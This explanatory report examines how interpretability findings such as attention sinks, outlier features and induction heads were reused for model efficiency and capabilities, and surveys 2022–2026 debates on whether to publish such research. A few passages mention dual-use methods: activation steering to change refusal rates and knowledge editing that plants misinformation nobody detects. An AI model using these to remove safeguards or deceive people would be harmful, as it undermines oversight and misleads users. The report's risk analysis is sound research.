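# Interpretability Findings Later Used for Model Efficiency and Capabilities

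## Inside a transformer, and what counts as a finding being reused

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A trained network contains billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. Some are curious, some want to repair faulty models, and many hope that a model people understand will be safer. In this report, an interpretability finding is any observation about what goes on inside a trained model, regardless of who made it or why.

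An interpretability finding is reused when a later engineering method relies on it or was prompted by it. For example, if researchers find that a few dimensions in a language model carry huge values, engineers can compress the model by storing those dimensions at high precision and the rest at lower precision. If the original work had another purpose, such as safety, and its reuse makes an AI system more capable or less expensive to run, the gain is called a capabilities externality. Safety researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the prospect of such gains is a reason to keep some findings private. That argument depends on how earlier findings were used, which is easier to follow with some knowledge of how a transformer works.

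### The parts of a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and this network design now underlies most language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process the way interpretability researchers generally do. Each token has a running vector, its hidden state, and each layer computes something from the hidden states and adds the result back in. Because layers add to this vector rather than replacing it, researchers call it the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which early components pass information to later ones. After the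 last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a next token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The hidden state had 512 dimensions in the original translation model. In Meta's Llama-3-70B it has 8,192, and there are 80 layers.

A layer has two parts. The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. The attention block moves information between tokens, and it consists of many attention heads working in parallel, 64 per layer in Llama-3-70B. For the token at position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ. For that token and every earlier one it also has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. Multiplying a hidden state by a learned matrix gives each of these. The head scores the match between query and key, turns the scores into proportions with a function called softmax, and outputs a weighted sum of the values:

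sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), summing over all positions m up to i

output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in the key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push softmax into a region where gradients are so small that the model barely learns. They also blocked each position from attending to later ones, so that the model cannot use the token it has to predict.

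The learned matrices are weights, which stay fixed after training. Hidden states, queries, keys and values are activations, which the model recomputes for each input. The proportions aᵢⱼ are also activations, despite their usual name, "attention weights". The distinction matters for compression because an engineer can inspect the weights before deploying a model, but the activations exist only while it runs.

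### Why attention has to go somewhere

A head processing the third token of a text might compute scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three tokens available. The exponentials of these scores, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which sum to one because the denominator is the sum of the numerators.

Now suppose that nothing in the text is relevant to this head and all three scores drop by ten, to −8, −9 and −10. The attention weights stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Uniformly poor matches therefore get as much total attention as excellent ones, which is a problem when the head should add nothing to the residual stream. One solution is to give a high score to a token with a small value vector. With scores of 5, 0 and 0, the first token gets 98.7 percent of the attention,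 so if its value vector is small, the head adds almost nothing.

Trained transformers do something very similar. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes how, in almost all of them, the unneeded attention lands on the first position, usually a marker with no meaning of its own. Such a token is called an attention sink. The sum-to-one constraint can be derived from the 2017 formula alone, but somebody had to look inside a trained model to learn that the surplus goes to the first token.

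### The KV cache

To process the thousandth token of a text, every head needs the keys and values of the 999 tokens before it. Those never change, because earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the model stores them and does not recompute them. This store is the KV cache. For a single text its size in bytes is

2 × L × n × d × s × w

where L is the number of layers, n the number of key-value heads per layer, d the length of each key or value vector, s the number of tokens so far and w the bytes per stored number. The 2 covers keys and values. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works this out for Llama-3-70B, whose 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values: 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 327,680 bytes for every token. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB. A million tokens need 328 GB, more than four of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 chips can hold, and that comes on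 top of 140 GB for the model's weights.

The cache also slows generation. When a model generates text for one user, it performs roughly one arithmetic operation for each byte it fetches from memory. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. When the model serves many users at once, they share each fetch of the weights, but each user's text has its own cache. In long texts, a smaller cache therefore speeds up generation as well as saving memory. In short texts, Singh points out, fetching the weights takes most of the time, so shrinking the cache hardly speeds up generation.

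Engineers can try to reduce each factor in the formula. Storing each number in fewer bits (quantization) lowers w, but unusually large values make this harder. Discarding old tokens reduces how many the cache has to hold, but engineers need to know which tokens the model cannot do without. Interpretability findings have most obviously helped efficiency in these two areas.

Model designers have meanwhile reduced L, the number of layers whose cache grows with the text. Qwen3.6-27B has full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and *Minima-KV* (2026) calculates that its cache grows by 65,536 bytes per token, exactly a fifth of the figure for Llama-3-70B. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers have a fixed-size memory, and only the other 24 have a growing cache. A method for managing the cache of a 2023 model may be less useful in a model with a much smaller cache.

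### Cheaper and better

An efficiency gain produces the same output with less compute, memory or time, while a capability gain produces better output. Even in principle the distinction is a little imprecise, because few methods leave the output exactly unchanged. Allocating cache memory in blocks does, but quantizing the cache or dropping tokens from it changes the results somewhat, and "same" then means that the loss in quality is small on the developers' tests.

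Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why efficiency gains, as well as capability gains, need watching for safety. They write a model's performance as a function of the money spent on computation, p = f(i), and let f improve over time. This improvement makes a given performance cost less, so more people can afford it (an access effect). Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The improvement also means that a given budget buys more performance, and the biggest spenders reach new levels of performance first (a performance effect). The paper distinguishes performance, a measured quantity such as prediction error, from capability, meaning the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance improves smoothly, whereas a capability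 may appear rather suddenly.

Their analysis concerns the resources needed to train a model. The resources needed to run one now affect capability even more directly, because reasoning models get better answers by generating more text before they answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) reports that at a context of one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the KV cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and says these savings make long tasks and longer reasoning feasible. The smaller V4 model matches the larger one's reasoning results when it gets a larger budget of reasoning tokens. This shows how saving memory can lead to better answers, but it isn't an example of reuse, because by DeepSeek's account most of the saving came from a new scheme for compressing the cache.

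Efficiency gains don't automatically become capability gains. Pilz and colleagues note that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so making them even cheaper to run adds no meaningful capability. Similarly, a method that cuts the cost of serving a model by a few percent may only save money. An efficiency gain therefore counts as a potential capability gain, and showing an actual one requires evidence that someone used the savings for more reasoning, longer texts or a larger model.

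### Which research counts as interpretability

The number of findings that have been candidates for reuse depends heavily on who counts as an interpretability researcher. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Two are social and refer either to work from a particular community that grew up around AI safety or to work from the whole field. The other two concern method. The narrow technical sense requires identifying a causal mechanism, a part of the network that transforms one internal quantity into another and so explains some of the path from input to output. The broad technical sense includes any study of a model's activations or weights.

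Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stay close to the narrow sense. They describe reverse engineering as taking a network apart, proposing a role for each part, and testing those proposals. They also list improved network design among the field's practical goals. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is stricter, requiring explanations to be causal, falsifiable and about the model itself. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, uses a broader sense that includes even informal study of outlier values and attention sinks.

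The definition determines which well-known cases count. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, so a model reading "ABABA" predicts "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe use them as their standard example of a mechanistic finding in the narrow sense. But some researchers require a complete causal path from input to output, and even induction heads don't meet that standard because they are only one component of the path. Outlier features are hidden-state dimensions with values many times larger than the rest. A description of where those values occur qualifies only in the broad sense. Attention sinks are harder to classify. The researchers who named them showed that deleting the first few tokens from the cache wrecks a model's output. That is an intervention with a measured effect, but it does more to show that the tokens matter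 than to explain how. Activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, is also an intervention that doesn't require a theory of the mechanism.

Under a strict definition of reuse, only induction heads and perhaps a few other findings count, and a reader could conclude that interpretability has hardly touched mainstream engineering. A broad definition gives a long list, mostly of efficiency gains. The broad list is the better starting point, but it includes some gains that were the purpose of the original work. Rizwan and colleagues recount that the attention sink was named by people trying to make long-running inference more efficient. Later models that build on the sink do reuse an interpretability finding in the broad sense, but the original efficiency gain was not an externality, because nobody was surprised by it and no safety researcher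 could have prevented it by keeping quiet.

### How strong is the link?

Claims that a finding "led to" a method can mean at least three different things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest form of reuse is motivation, where the people who built a method cite the finding as a reason for trying it. This requires only a sentence in the later paper, which is easy to write. Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, had annotators label nearly 2,000 citations in language-processing papers, recording what each citation was for and whether it was essential to understanding the new contribution. The annotators judged 7 percent of the 98 motivating citations essential, compared with 98 percent of the 365 citations to data or methods that a paper actually used. The remaining motivating citations placed the paper among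 related work. The sample is small and a decade old, but the gap is wide enough that a motivating citation by itself should carry little weight.

Technical dependence is a stronger claim. It means that the method works on the thing the finding described. DeepSeek-V4 is a clear example. Each attention head gets one extra learned number z, and exp(z) is added to the denominator of the softmax, with a citation to the work on attention sinks. In the earlier three-token example, if z is 0, scores of 2, 1 and 0 now give attention weights that sum to 0.92, and scores of −8, −9 and −10 give weights that sum to about 0.0005. The head can therefore output almost nothing without a sink token. An equation or released code can show that the component is present, but measuring how much it contributes takes a controlled comparison. This can be between the same model with and without the component or, if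 the method protects the sink, between that method and a version that protects randomly chosen tokens instead.

For decisions about secrecy, the most important claim is that without the finding, the method would not have appeared when it did. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) includes this counterfactual condition in its definition of useful interpretability, which must inform decisions that "would not have been taken otherwise". The test is demanding because nobody can rerun history without a particular paper, so the evidence has to be historical. It could include dated accounts from the inventors, earlier attempts that failed because they lacked the finding, or a long period in which nobody else had the same idea.

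The case that a later method depended on a finding is weaker if others invented the method independently, as often happens. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that simultaneous discovery is a normal feature of science, and *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) supports this with many examples from Nobel Prize-winning work, including the Higgs mechanism. When several groups are pursuing the same efficiency gain on the same hardware, the default guess should probably be that a finding made the method arrive months earlier. This is a judgement that particular cases could overturn.

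One of these links can hold without the others. A method can depend on a finding that its inventors rediscovered and never cited. A finding can also inspire a design that doesn't rely on it once built. In that case the counterfactual claim may be true, but a test for technical dependence would miss the connection. Induction heads may be an example of this second case. Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that uses a fixed-size memory instead of a growing cache. Potts writes that the discovery of induction heads led to better models of the same family. Neither statement shows whether the designers needed the idea or only cited it, and only the designers' own papers can help settle that.

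## The criteria proposed for publishing an interpretability result

AI safety researchers proposed most of the existing publication criteria between June 2022 and July 2023, many of them on the public forum LessWrong. They hoped interpretability would help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. By April 2023, two papers on new model architectures had cited the discovery of induction heads as a core motivation, which gave the researchers a specific example of interpretability work that may have had the side effect of advancing capabilities.

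### Measuring safety and capability separately

The earliest proposal relies on measurement. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) observe that many safety metrics improve whenever a model gets smarter. A researcher who improves such a metric may just have built a smarter model. The effect on overall risk is then unclear, because a smarter model can be safer or more dangerous.

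They recommend that researchers measure both the safety goal, such as how well a model detects anomalous inputs, and general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games. Work counts as safety progress if it improves safety relative to general capability, and more cautious researchers should look for methods that leave general capability roughly unchanged. For instance, people who want truthful models should work on honesty and calibration, since making a model more accurate is ordinary capability research.

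Some researchers reply that they have to advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems remain, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. The second answer slightly weakens their criterion, because an accidental contribution to an advance does less harm if others will make that advance anyway.

An appendix to the paper contains a 15-item questionnaire that researchers can fill in about their own work. In one item, they name a way in which the work hastens general capabilities. In another, they check a box if the work improves or facilitates research towards any of a long list of goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika list efficiency, scalability and data compression alongside reasoning and planning, so they were worried about cheaper models as well as smarter ones.

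Their completed examples leave a lot of room for judgement. One concerns a paper on moral behaviour in text-based games, whose researchers had modified a popular software library so that GPT-2 generated text more efficiently. The form describes this as a contribution to capabilities research, but the box is unchecked because the change was minor and other tools gave similar speedups. Another concerns adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it. Other researchers had used the technique to improve language models, but the box is again unchecked, partly because that improvement was not in the original paper.

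That last reason is a problem for interpretability, because any reuse comes later, from other people. The two measurements have a similar weakness. A description of outlier features doesn't change any model, so its measured effect on capability is zero at publication, even if engineers use it later. The questionnaire is better suited to such findings, because even a bare observation can facilitate research towards efficiency.

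Hendrycks expected interpretability to do little to advance capabilities. In a post on open problems, part of a series called Pragmatic AI Safety, he and a co-author wrote that insights from transparency research had not helped anyone understand how to improve models, and that the work was "not having any impact on capabilities research". The post does not count as transparency research studies of scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with model size, data and computation, and which might well have externalities.

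### Three routes to a capability gain

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, April 2023) is the fullest discussion of the question. The post describes three ways an interpretability result could make models more capable.

- **Direct insight.** The interpretability work itself produces a better model, for instance because a change meant to make a network easier to understand also improves its performance. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case. The closest was a design called SoLU, which made a network more interpretable at almost no cost in capability.
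- **Motivation.** A finding prompts someone to try a new idea. Their evidence was the pair of architecture papers, whose authors had confirmed the link.
- **Supporting tool.** A developer who can reliably check whether a network has learned a concept can fine-tune it, look inside, and try again much faster. The tool speeds up the work even if nobody learns anything general from it.

Hobbhahn and Chan concede that most capability advances had come from high-level ideas and trial and error, and that work on concrete trained networks had made a counterfactual difference to very few. But they think an interpretability tool is probably useful for capabilities in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. If so, interpretability may have contributed little to capabilities only because it did not yet work very well.

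One researcher whose opinion they collected, named only as Lucius, goes further. Lucius thinks proper alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. Anyone who could do that could probably also build far better models than today's, because the designers of current architectures found them mostly by guesswork.

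Hobbhahn and Chan also argue that the effects of findings are heavy-tailed: most findings change almost nothing, and a few, like the original transformer paper, change the whole field. A record of publishing minor results without harm is therefore weak evidence that publishing a major one would be safe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each finding has a 1 percent chance of an effect of 1,000 units and otherwise has an effect of 1 unit. The rare large findings then account for 91 percent of the expected total, but someone who publishes five findings has a 95 percent chance (0.99⁵) of seeing only small effects, and a group that publishes a hundred still has a 37 percent chance. Any distribution with a similar tail has the same consequence.

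The proposal's example of a possible major result is a breakthrough on superposition, the way networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions. Such a breakthrough could reveal much of what a language model computes, and it could also cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. The benefits of publishing are heavy-tailed, as the harms are, so heavy tails alone are not a reason for secrecy. But they do make a few publication decisions far more important than the rest, and those deserve some thought beforehand because nobody can take a result back once it is online.

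### Weighing the result and choosing an audience

Hobbhahn and Chan propose weighing how easily the work advances alignment against how much people could use it to advance capabilities. They roughly rank types of results by risk. Foundational insights about how networks function carry the most risk, because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. Detection techniques carry less. Their example is probing, which involves training a simple classifier on a model's activations to find out whether they contain certain information. Further evidence for a known finding, such as another circuit of a familiar kind, carries very little risk.

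The researcher then decides how widely to share the result. The options, from smallest to largest audience, are to send a private document to a few trusted people, post on LessWrong or the related Alignment Forum, upload a preprint, or submit to a conference. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend that work with high capability potential start with the trusted few, since most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems. Wider publication mainly brings less direct benefits, such as recruits to the field and citations for the researcher. These steps do not reliably limit who sees the work, though. Neel Nanda's study of how a small network learned modular arithmetic spread through academia after tweets about it went viral.

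They also tell beginners not to worry much, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do serious harm. Anyone who suspects otherwise can ask a more senior researcher.

Nate Soares (2023) argues in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that researchers should keep their work closed insofar as it gives them an understanding of AI that could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. Soares did not think the field was near that point, and thought that closing it would hinder growth it needed. But if interpretability ever succeeds enough to matter strategically, Soares expects it to lead by accident to serious capability improvements before it makes AI safe, so researchers will have to go private before then. Soares would like a network across organisations whose members share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to push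 the frontier. Soares also thinks it matters much more to keep direct capabilities research private.

Nanda, in a contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, proposes a narrower test of whether the result would directly help a capabilities researcher in a way that does not lead to interpretability understanding. Nanda considers indirect effects, such as growing the field or producing a fundamental insight that someone later builds on, too hard to predict, and worrying about them paralysing. Taken literally, the test would rule out publishing hardly any results, because almost any real finding adds understanding. Even induction heads, which Nanda mentions as an example of the direct effects that cause concern, would be publishable under this test, because researchers learned a great deal from them about how transformers work.

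Nanda cares more about which projects people choose than about whether they publish the results, and thinks research that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing, since the same person could work on something with a clearer benefit. Stephen Casper, another contributor, broadly agrees and adds that secret work can still leak or inspire copies. Choosing projects this way makes the decision to publish less important, but researchers must then predict harm earlier, when they know even less about what the project will find.

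### Sorting results by what they reveal

Four rules of thumb from May 2023 sort research by whether it increases human control over an AI system. Under these rules, research is dangerous if it gives a clearer understanding of a model's thinking without a reliable way to change that thinking, or if it makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train. It is less dangerous if people use it to improve the safety of a model they rely on at the expense of power or generality, or if it works as part of a steering mechanism. The reasoning is that developers can use an understanding of a model's internals to improve the model, whereas safety also requires a way to act on that understanding.

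These control rules conflict with Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking over probing. Under the control rules, probing is dangerous because it reveals something about a model without providing a way to control it. Hobbhahn and Chan consider it fairly safe because it rarely has implications for how people build models. Hendrycks and a co-author describe a mechanism that would support the control rules. Lie detection, which may involve analysing a model's internal representations, could uncover knowledge the model has but does not show, and developers might then be able to draw out more advanced behaviour.

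The control rules are also rather lenient on steering, since control helps safety only when the person using it wants it to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, describes how activation steering can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Whoever runs the model chooses the direction. The survey makes the same point about knowledge editing, which changes specific facts stored in a model's weights: more precise methods make it easier to plant misinformation that nobody detects.

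Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, distinguish safer from riskier research in three different ways. They consider it much safer to work out an AI's values than its plans, because developers can feed information about its plans back into the system to make it plan better. They consider interpretability for human readers much safer than interpretability for AI readers, because a system that understands itself can improve itself more easily. They also think very niche research, such as Nanda's analysis of modular arithmetic, is unlikely to increase capabilities, although they admit that general techniques developed along the way can have unforeseen uses.

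Their main example of an insight that raised capabilities is DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which found a better balance between model size and training data and led directly to a stronger model. Hendrycks and a co-author had defined transparency research to exclude this kind of work. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous interpretability is comes from differences in how people define it.

Human and AI readers have become harder to separate since 2023. Any model with internet access can read a published paper. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers now also give language-model agents interpretability methods, including probing and circuit discovery, as tools to call on their own. These tools have not yet given the agents a clear advantage over studying a model's behaviour from outside. But a researcher who releases a tool today should expect AI systems to use it,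 so this criterion now applies to much more research than when Shovelain and Mckernon proposed it.

### The case for publishing openly

Hobbhahn and Chan begin with the benefits of publishing. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people building on each other's work, and newcomers rarely see privately circulated documents. Publishing helps researchers get jobs and grants, attracts academics to the field, and exposes results to criticism. People also take more care over work they know others will read.

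Richard, another researcher they asked, thinks publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work is straightforwardly good. Richard suspects that people object more because they follow a moral rule against contributing to capabilities than because they have estimated the consequences. Richard also thinks that people concerned with moral rules have bigger problems to address, such as their movement's relationship with AI companies.

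A commenter on the post argues that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, a shared result should help the smaller field relatively more. Suppose a result saves ten researcher-years of work on each side. For a field of 100 people that is about five weeks of progress, and for a field of 10,000 it is about nine hours. But this assumes that the total saving is the same on both sides. If the result instead saves each reader the same amount of time, both fields speed up equally. A trick that makes every training run cheaper is probably closer to this second case, because its value grows with the number of runs, while an idea that one team needs only once is closer to the first.

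Secrecy has a further drawback if interpretability consists largely of tools. A commenter on Soares's post points out that tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain, fix the documentation and add options. PyTorch, the standard software library for building neural networks, developed this way. If one great insight could solve interpretability, a small closed group might find it, but such a group is unlikely to produce an excellent toolkit that every developer uses. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months ahead of schedule five years from now if developers could by then look inside their models and routinely did so.

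Other defenders of openness consider who does the research. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne commented on Hobbhahn and Chan's post that some colleagues already publish many papers that safety researchers would call capabilities work. If these colleagues switched to interpretability, the mathematician argued, they would probably choose problems useful for both safety and capabilities, which would still be an improvement. A commenter on Soares's post worries that if only people who take the risks seriously hold back, people who don't will build the most advanced systems.

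Better understanding might also lead to efficient, interpretable models, and Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that a world with such models could be safer than one where developers get the same capability through scale and trial and error. They doubt it would last, because others would soon modify the designs and make them opaque again. A commenter objects that someone who builds a very powerful AI out of well-understood components still doesn't understand the AI.

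James Payor describes a pattern in which interpretability researchers come to understand something about current networks, and that understanding then helps someone design a better architecture or quantize a network so that it runs faster. The new network is more complicated, and the understanding has been used up. Payor would like researchers to share results mainly within a trusted group, and thinks people overestimate what they gain by sharing more widely.

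One defender of openness, commenting under the same post, would withhold only results that raise a definite suspicion, because they see no special reason to think interpretability increases capabilities. They compare this to nuclear physics, where physicists had good reason to withhold particular results that bore on building a bomb, but would have achieved very little by withholding physics in general because someone might somehow make a bomb with it.

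Another commenter doubts that anyone can form such suspicions reliably. Neural network theory may not divide into a part for safety and a part for capability, just as quantum mechanics does not divide into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. Even if some insights do favour one side, the field may take years to work out which ones. This is the most serious objection to all the criteria that sort results in advance, and it applies equally to selective secrecy and selective openness. Someone convinced by it would have to choose a single policy for the whole field.

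### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not settled the matter. Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 list of open problems includes how to mitigate the downside risks of interpretability research and how to communicate results to minimize the risk of misuse.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to weigh possible harm before they publish detailed analyses and to coordinate with developers, but argues that dual use does not justify restricting the research. Its main concerns differ from those of 2023, and it groups the risks of mechanistic interpretability into false confidence in a model's safety, failure of methods in deployment, exploitation by malicious users, and the diversion of resources from other research. It does not list making AI cheaper or more capable as a separate category. Someone who follows this advice might carefully consider whether to publish a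 method for removing refusals without asking the same question about a method that halves the cost of running a model.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes the most developed recent scheme, which covers AI safety research in general. It has four levels of disclosure, from public release to restricted and delayed sharing. At one level, researchers share model weights, prompts or evaluation records with vetted people who can replicate the study under agreed terms. At another, they announce the restriction and the reason for it, then release the material once the risk falls or someone finds a way to mitigate it. The aim is to let others check the evidence for a claim without giving everyone the capability.

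Restricting access works well when the dangerous part is an object, such as a set of weights, but less well for many interpretability findings, where it is an idea that fits in a sentence. Once researchers tell the public that the first token absorbs surplus attention, they cannot keep engineers from using the fact. Competitors could learn where to look even from an announcement that a restricted result about attention exists.

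Potts recommends nearly the opposite of secrecy, urging interpretability researchers to seek methods that offer a clear path from analysis to better models and to learn from analyses that have already improved models. On this view, reuse is evidence that the research works. Published company policies specifically on interpretability results are hard to find, so individual researchers and their employers seem to decide case by case what to publish.

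### The criteria as predictions

Each criterion rests on an assumption about which findings capability researchers will reuse, or about how well anyone can predict this. Later events can refute these assumptions, though not the advice itself.

| Criterion | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure safety and capability separately (Hendrycks and Mazeika) | Findings with no measured effect on capability at publication seldom lead to large gains later | Several large gains that began with observations that changed no model |
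| Rank by type of result (Hobbhahn and Chan) | Foundational insights lead to larger gains than probes, and repeat findings lead to almost none | Probes or repeat findings behind many of the large gains |
| Heavy tails (Hobbhahn and Chan) | A few findings account for most of the total gain | Similar gains from a large number of findings |
| Limit the audience (Hobbhahn and Chan) | Engineers take up conference papers sooner and more often than forum posts of similar value | No difference between venues |
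| Close research near the frontier (Soares) | Interpretability yields serious capability gains before it makes AI safe | Major safety successes without comparable capability gains |
| Hold back only direct help (Nanda, in Hobbhahn and Chan) | Authors can foresee direct uses but not indirect ones | Large indirect gains that authors could have foreseen, or direct uses that surprised them |
| Prefer control to description (the May 2023 rules) | Descriptive findings raise capability more than steering methods do | Steering methods that developers use mainly to improve performance |
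| Prefer values, human readers and niche results (Shovelain and Mckernon) | Work on plans, tools for AI readers and general results produce most of the gains | A major gain from a niche result or from research on a model's values |
| Publish by default (Richard and others, in Hobbhahn and Chan) | Open results help safety more, relative to the size of the field, than they help capabilities | Many capability uses and few safety uses of the same findings |

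A fair test has to classify each finding by what its authors could have known at the time. Otherwise any finding that led to a large gain will look foundational in retrospect, and the test could not disprove Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking. The record also leaves out findings that researchers kept private. If they were good at spotting dangerous results, the published findings will make interpretability look safer than it is.

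Publishing by default is harder to test than the sorting rules because it requires counting safety benefits as well as capability gains. Soares's prediction may be the hardest to test, because it concerns a time when interpretability works well enough to matter strategically. Soares expected few serious capability gains before then, so finding few would not count against the prediction.

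## Experiments on outlier features and low-precision arithmetic

Among the uses of observations about activations, quantization has the best experimental evidence. Quantizing a model to 8 or 4 bits reduces its accuracy, largely because of outlier features, the few dimensions with very large values. Engineers have found several ways around this problem, and they can determine what each method depends on fairly easily by running the same model with and without it. It is harder to establish whether they needed interpretability research to find these methods.

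### Rounding to 8 bits

Language models usually run on 16-bit floating-point numbers. An 8-bit integer takes half the memory, and chips multiply such integers faster, but it has only 256 possible values. The most common conversion is absmax quantization, which scales a group of numbers so that the largest absolute value becomes 127 and then rounds each to the nearest integer:

q = round(127 · x / max|x|)

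Multiplying q by max|x| / 127 gives an approximation of x. This factor is the step size, the gap between neighbouring values that the 8-bit version can represent, and the rounding error is at most half a step.

The largest absolute value in the vector (0.30, −1.20, 0.08, 2.00, −0.55) is 2.00, so the quantization step is 0.016. If the vector also contains a 60, the step becomes 0.47.

| Original value | Integer without the 60 | Recovered value | Integer with the 60 | Recovered value |
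|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 19 | 0.299 | 1 | 0.472 |
| −1.20 | −76 | −1.197 | −3 | −1.417 |
| 0.08 | 5 | 0.079 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 127 | 2.000 | 4 | 1.890 |
| −0.55 | −35 | −0.551 | −1 | −0.472 |

The 60 has no error, but the average error of the other five values rises about a hundredfold, from 0.0013 to 0.13. The step grew only thirtyfold, and the rest of the increase is specific to these numbers, since 2.00 had no error when it was the maximum.

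In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) give a formula for how many 8-bit quantization levels a dimension can use when the matrix contains outliers. If mᵢ is the largest absolute value in that dimension and m is the largest in the whole matrix, the dimension has about 256 · mᵢ/m levels. They found outliers about 100 times larger than most activations, which leaves an ordinary dimension with two or three levels. The resulting errors accumulate from layer to layer.

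### How researchers found the outliers

In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues set weights to zero to learn which parts of a model matter, not to compress it. They worked mainly on BERT, an early Google transformer that fills in missing words. Other researchers had found that transformers tolerate zeroed weights well. In the standard BERT model, only 2 of 768 dimensions had unusually extreme parameters in the normalization step at the end of each layer. Zeroing those parameters in every layer, 48 in total, raised the model's prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 randomly chosen parameters raised it to 2.31, averaged over 1,000 trials. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, zeroing the extreme parameters raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

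Removing the two dimensions before fine-tuning BERT lowered performance by less than 3 points on every task, while removing them afterwards lowered it by up to 44 points. So a trained model relies heavily on its outliers, but it can learn to work without them.

Four months later, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) reached the same conclusion in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, while working at the chip company Qualcomm on making BERT run on small devices. Converting the model to 8 bits cut its average score on a standard set of language tasks from 83.1 to 71.0. With only the weights in 8 bits, the score was 83.2, so the problem was in the activations. They then quantized everything except one kind of activation at a time. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, full quantization reduced the score from 84.9 to 42.7,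 but leaving only the sums that feed-forward blocks write into the residual stream unquantized brought it back to 82.6. Plots of those sums showed very large values in a few dimensions. These values were connected to heads that attend mostly to a separator token, an early observation of what researchers later called an attention sink.

An engineer whose compression attempt fails can therefore find the outliers in a few routine steps, which weakens any claim that quantization needed interpretability.

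In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied how outliers change with model size. They analysed ten models from three sources, with up to 13 billion parameters, and counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and 6 percent of token positions. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from about 65 to 100 percent, and the share of affected token positions rose from 35 to 75 percent. Ordinary 8-bit methods began to fail at about the same size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model had roughly 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same 6 dimensions.

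Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000 percent, even though they made up only about 0.1 percent of the features. Zeroing 7 random dimensions instead raised it by 0.1 percent. Zeroing the outliers also reduced the average share of attention that went to a head's top token from about 40 percent to about 20 percent.

The importance of the outliers is well established, since two groups using random controls found that they matter in quite different models. The sudden jump in outliers at 6.7 billion parameters is less certain. The 6-billion-parameter model came from the research group EleutherAI and the 6.7-billion-parameter one from Meta, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. Dettmers and colleagues also found that the jump became a smooth curve when they plotted outliers against perplexity instead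 of model size.

### Keeping the outliers in 16 bits

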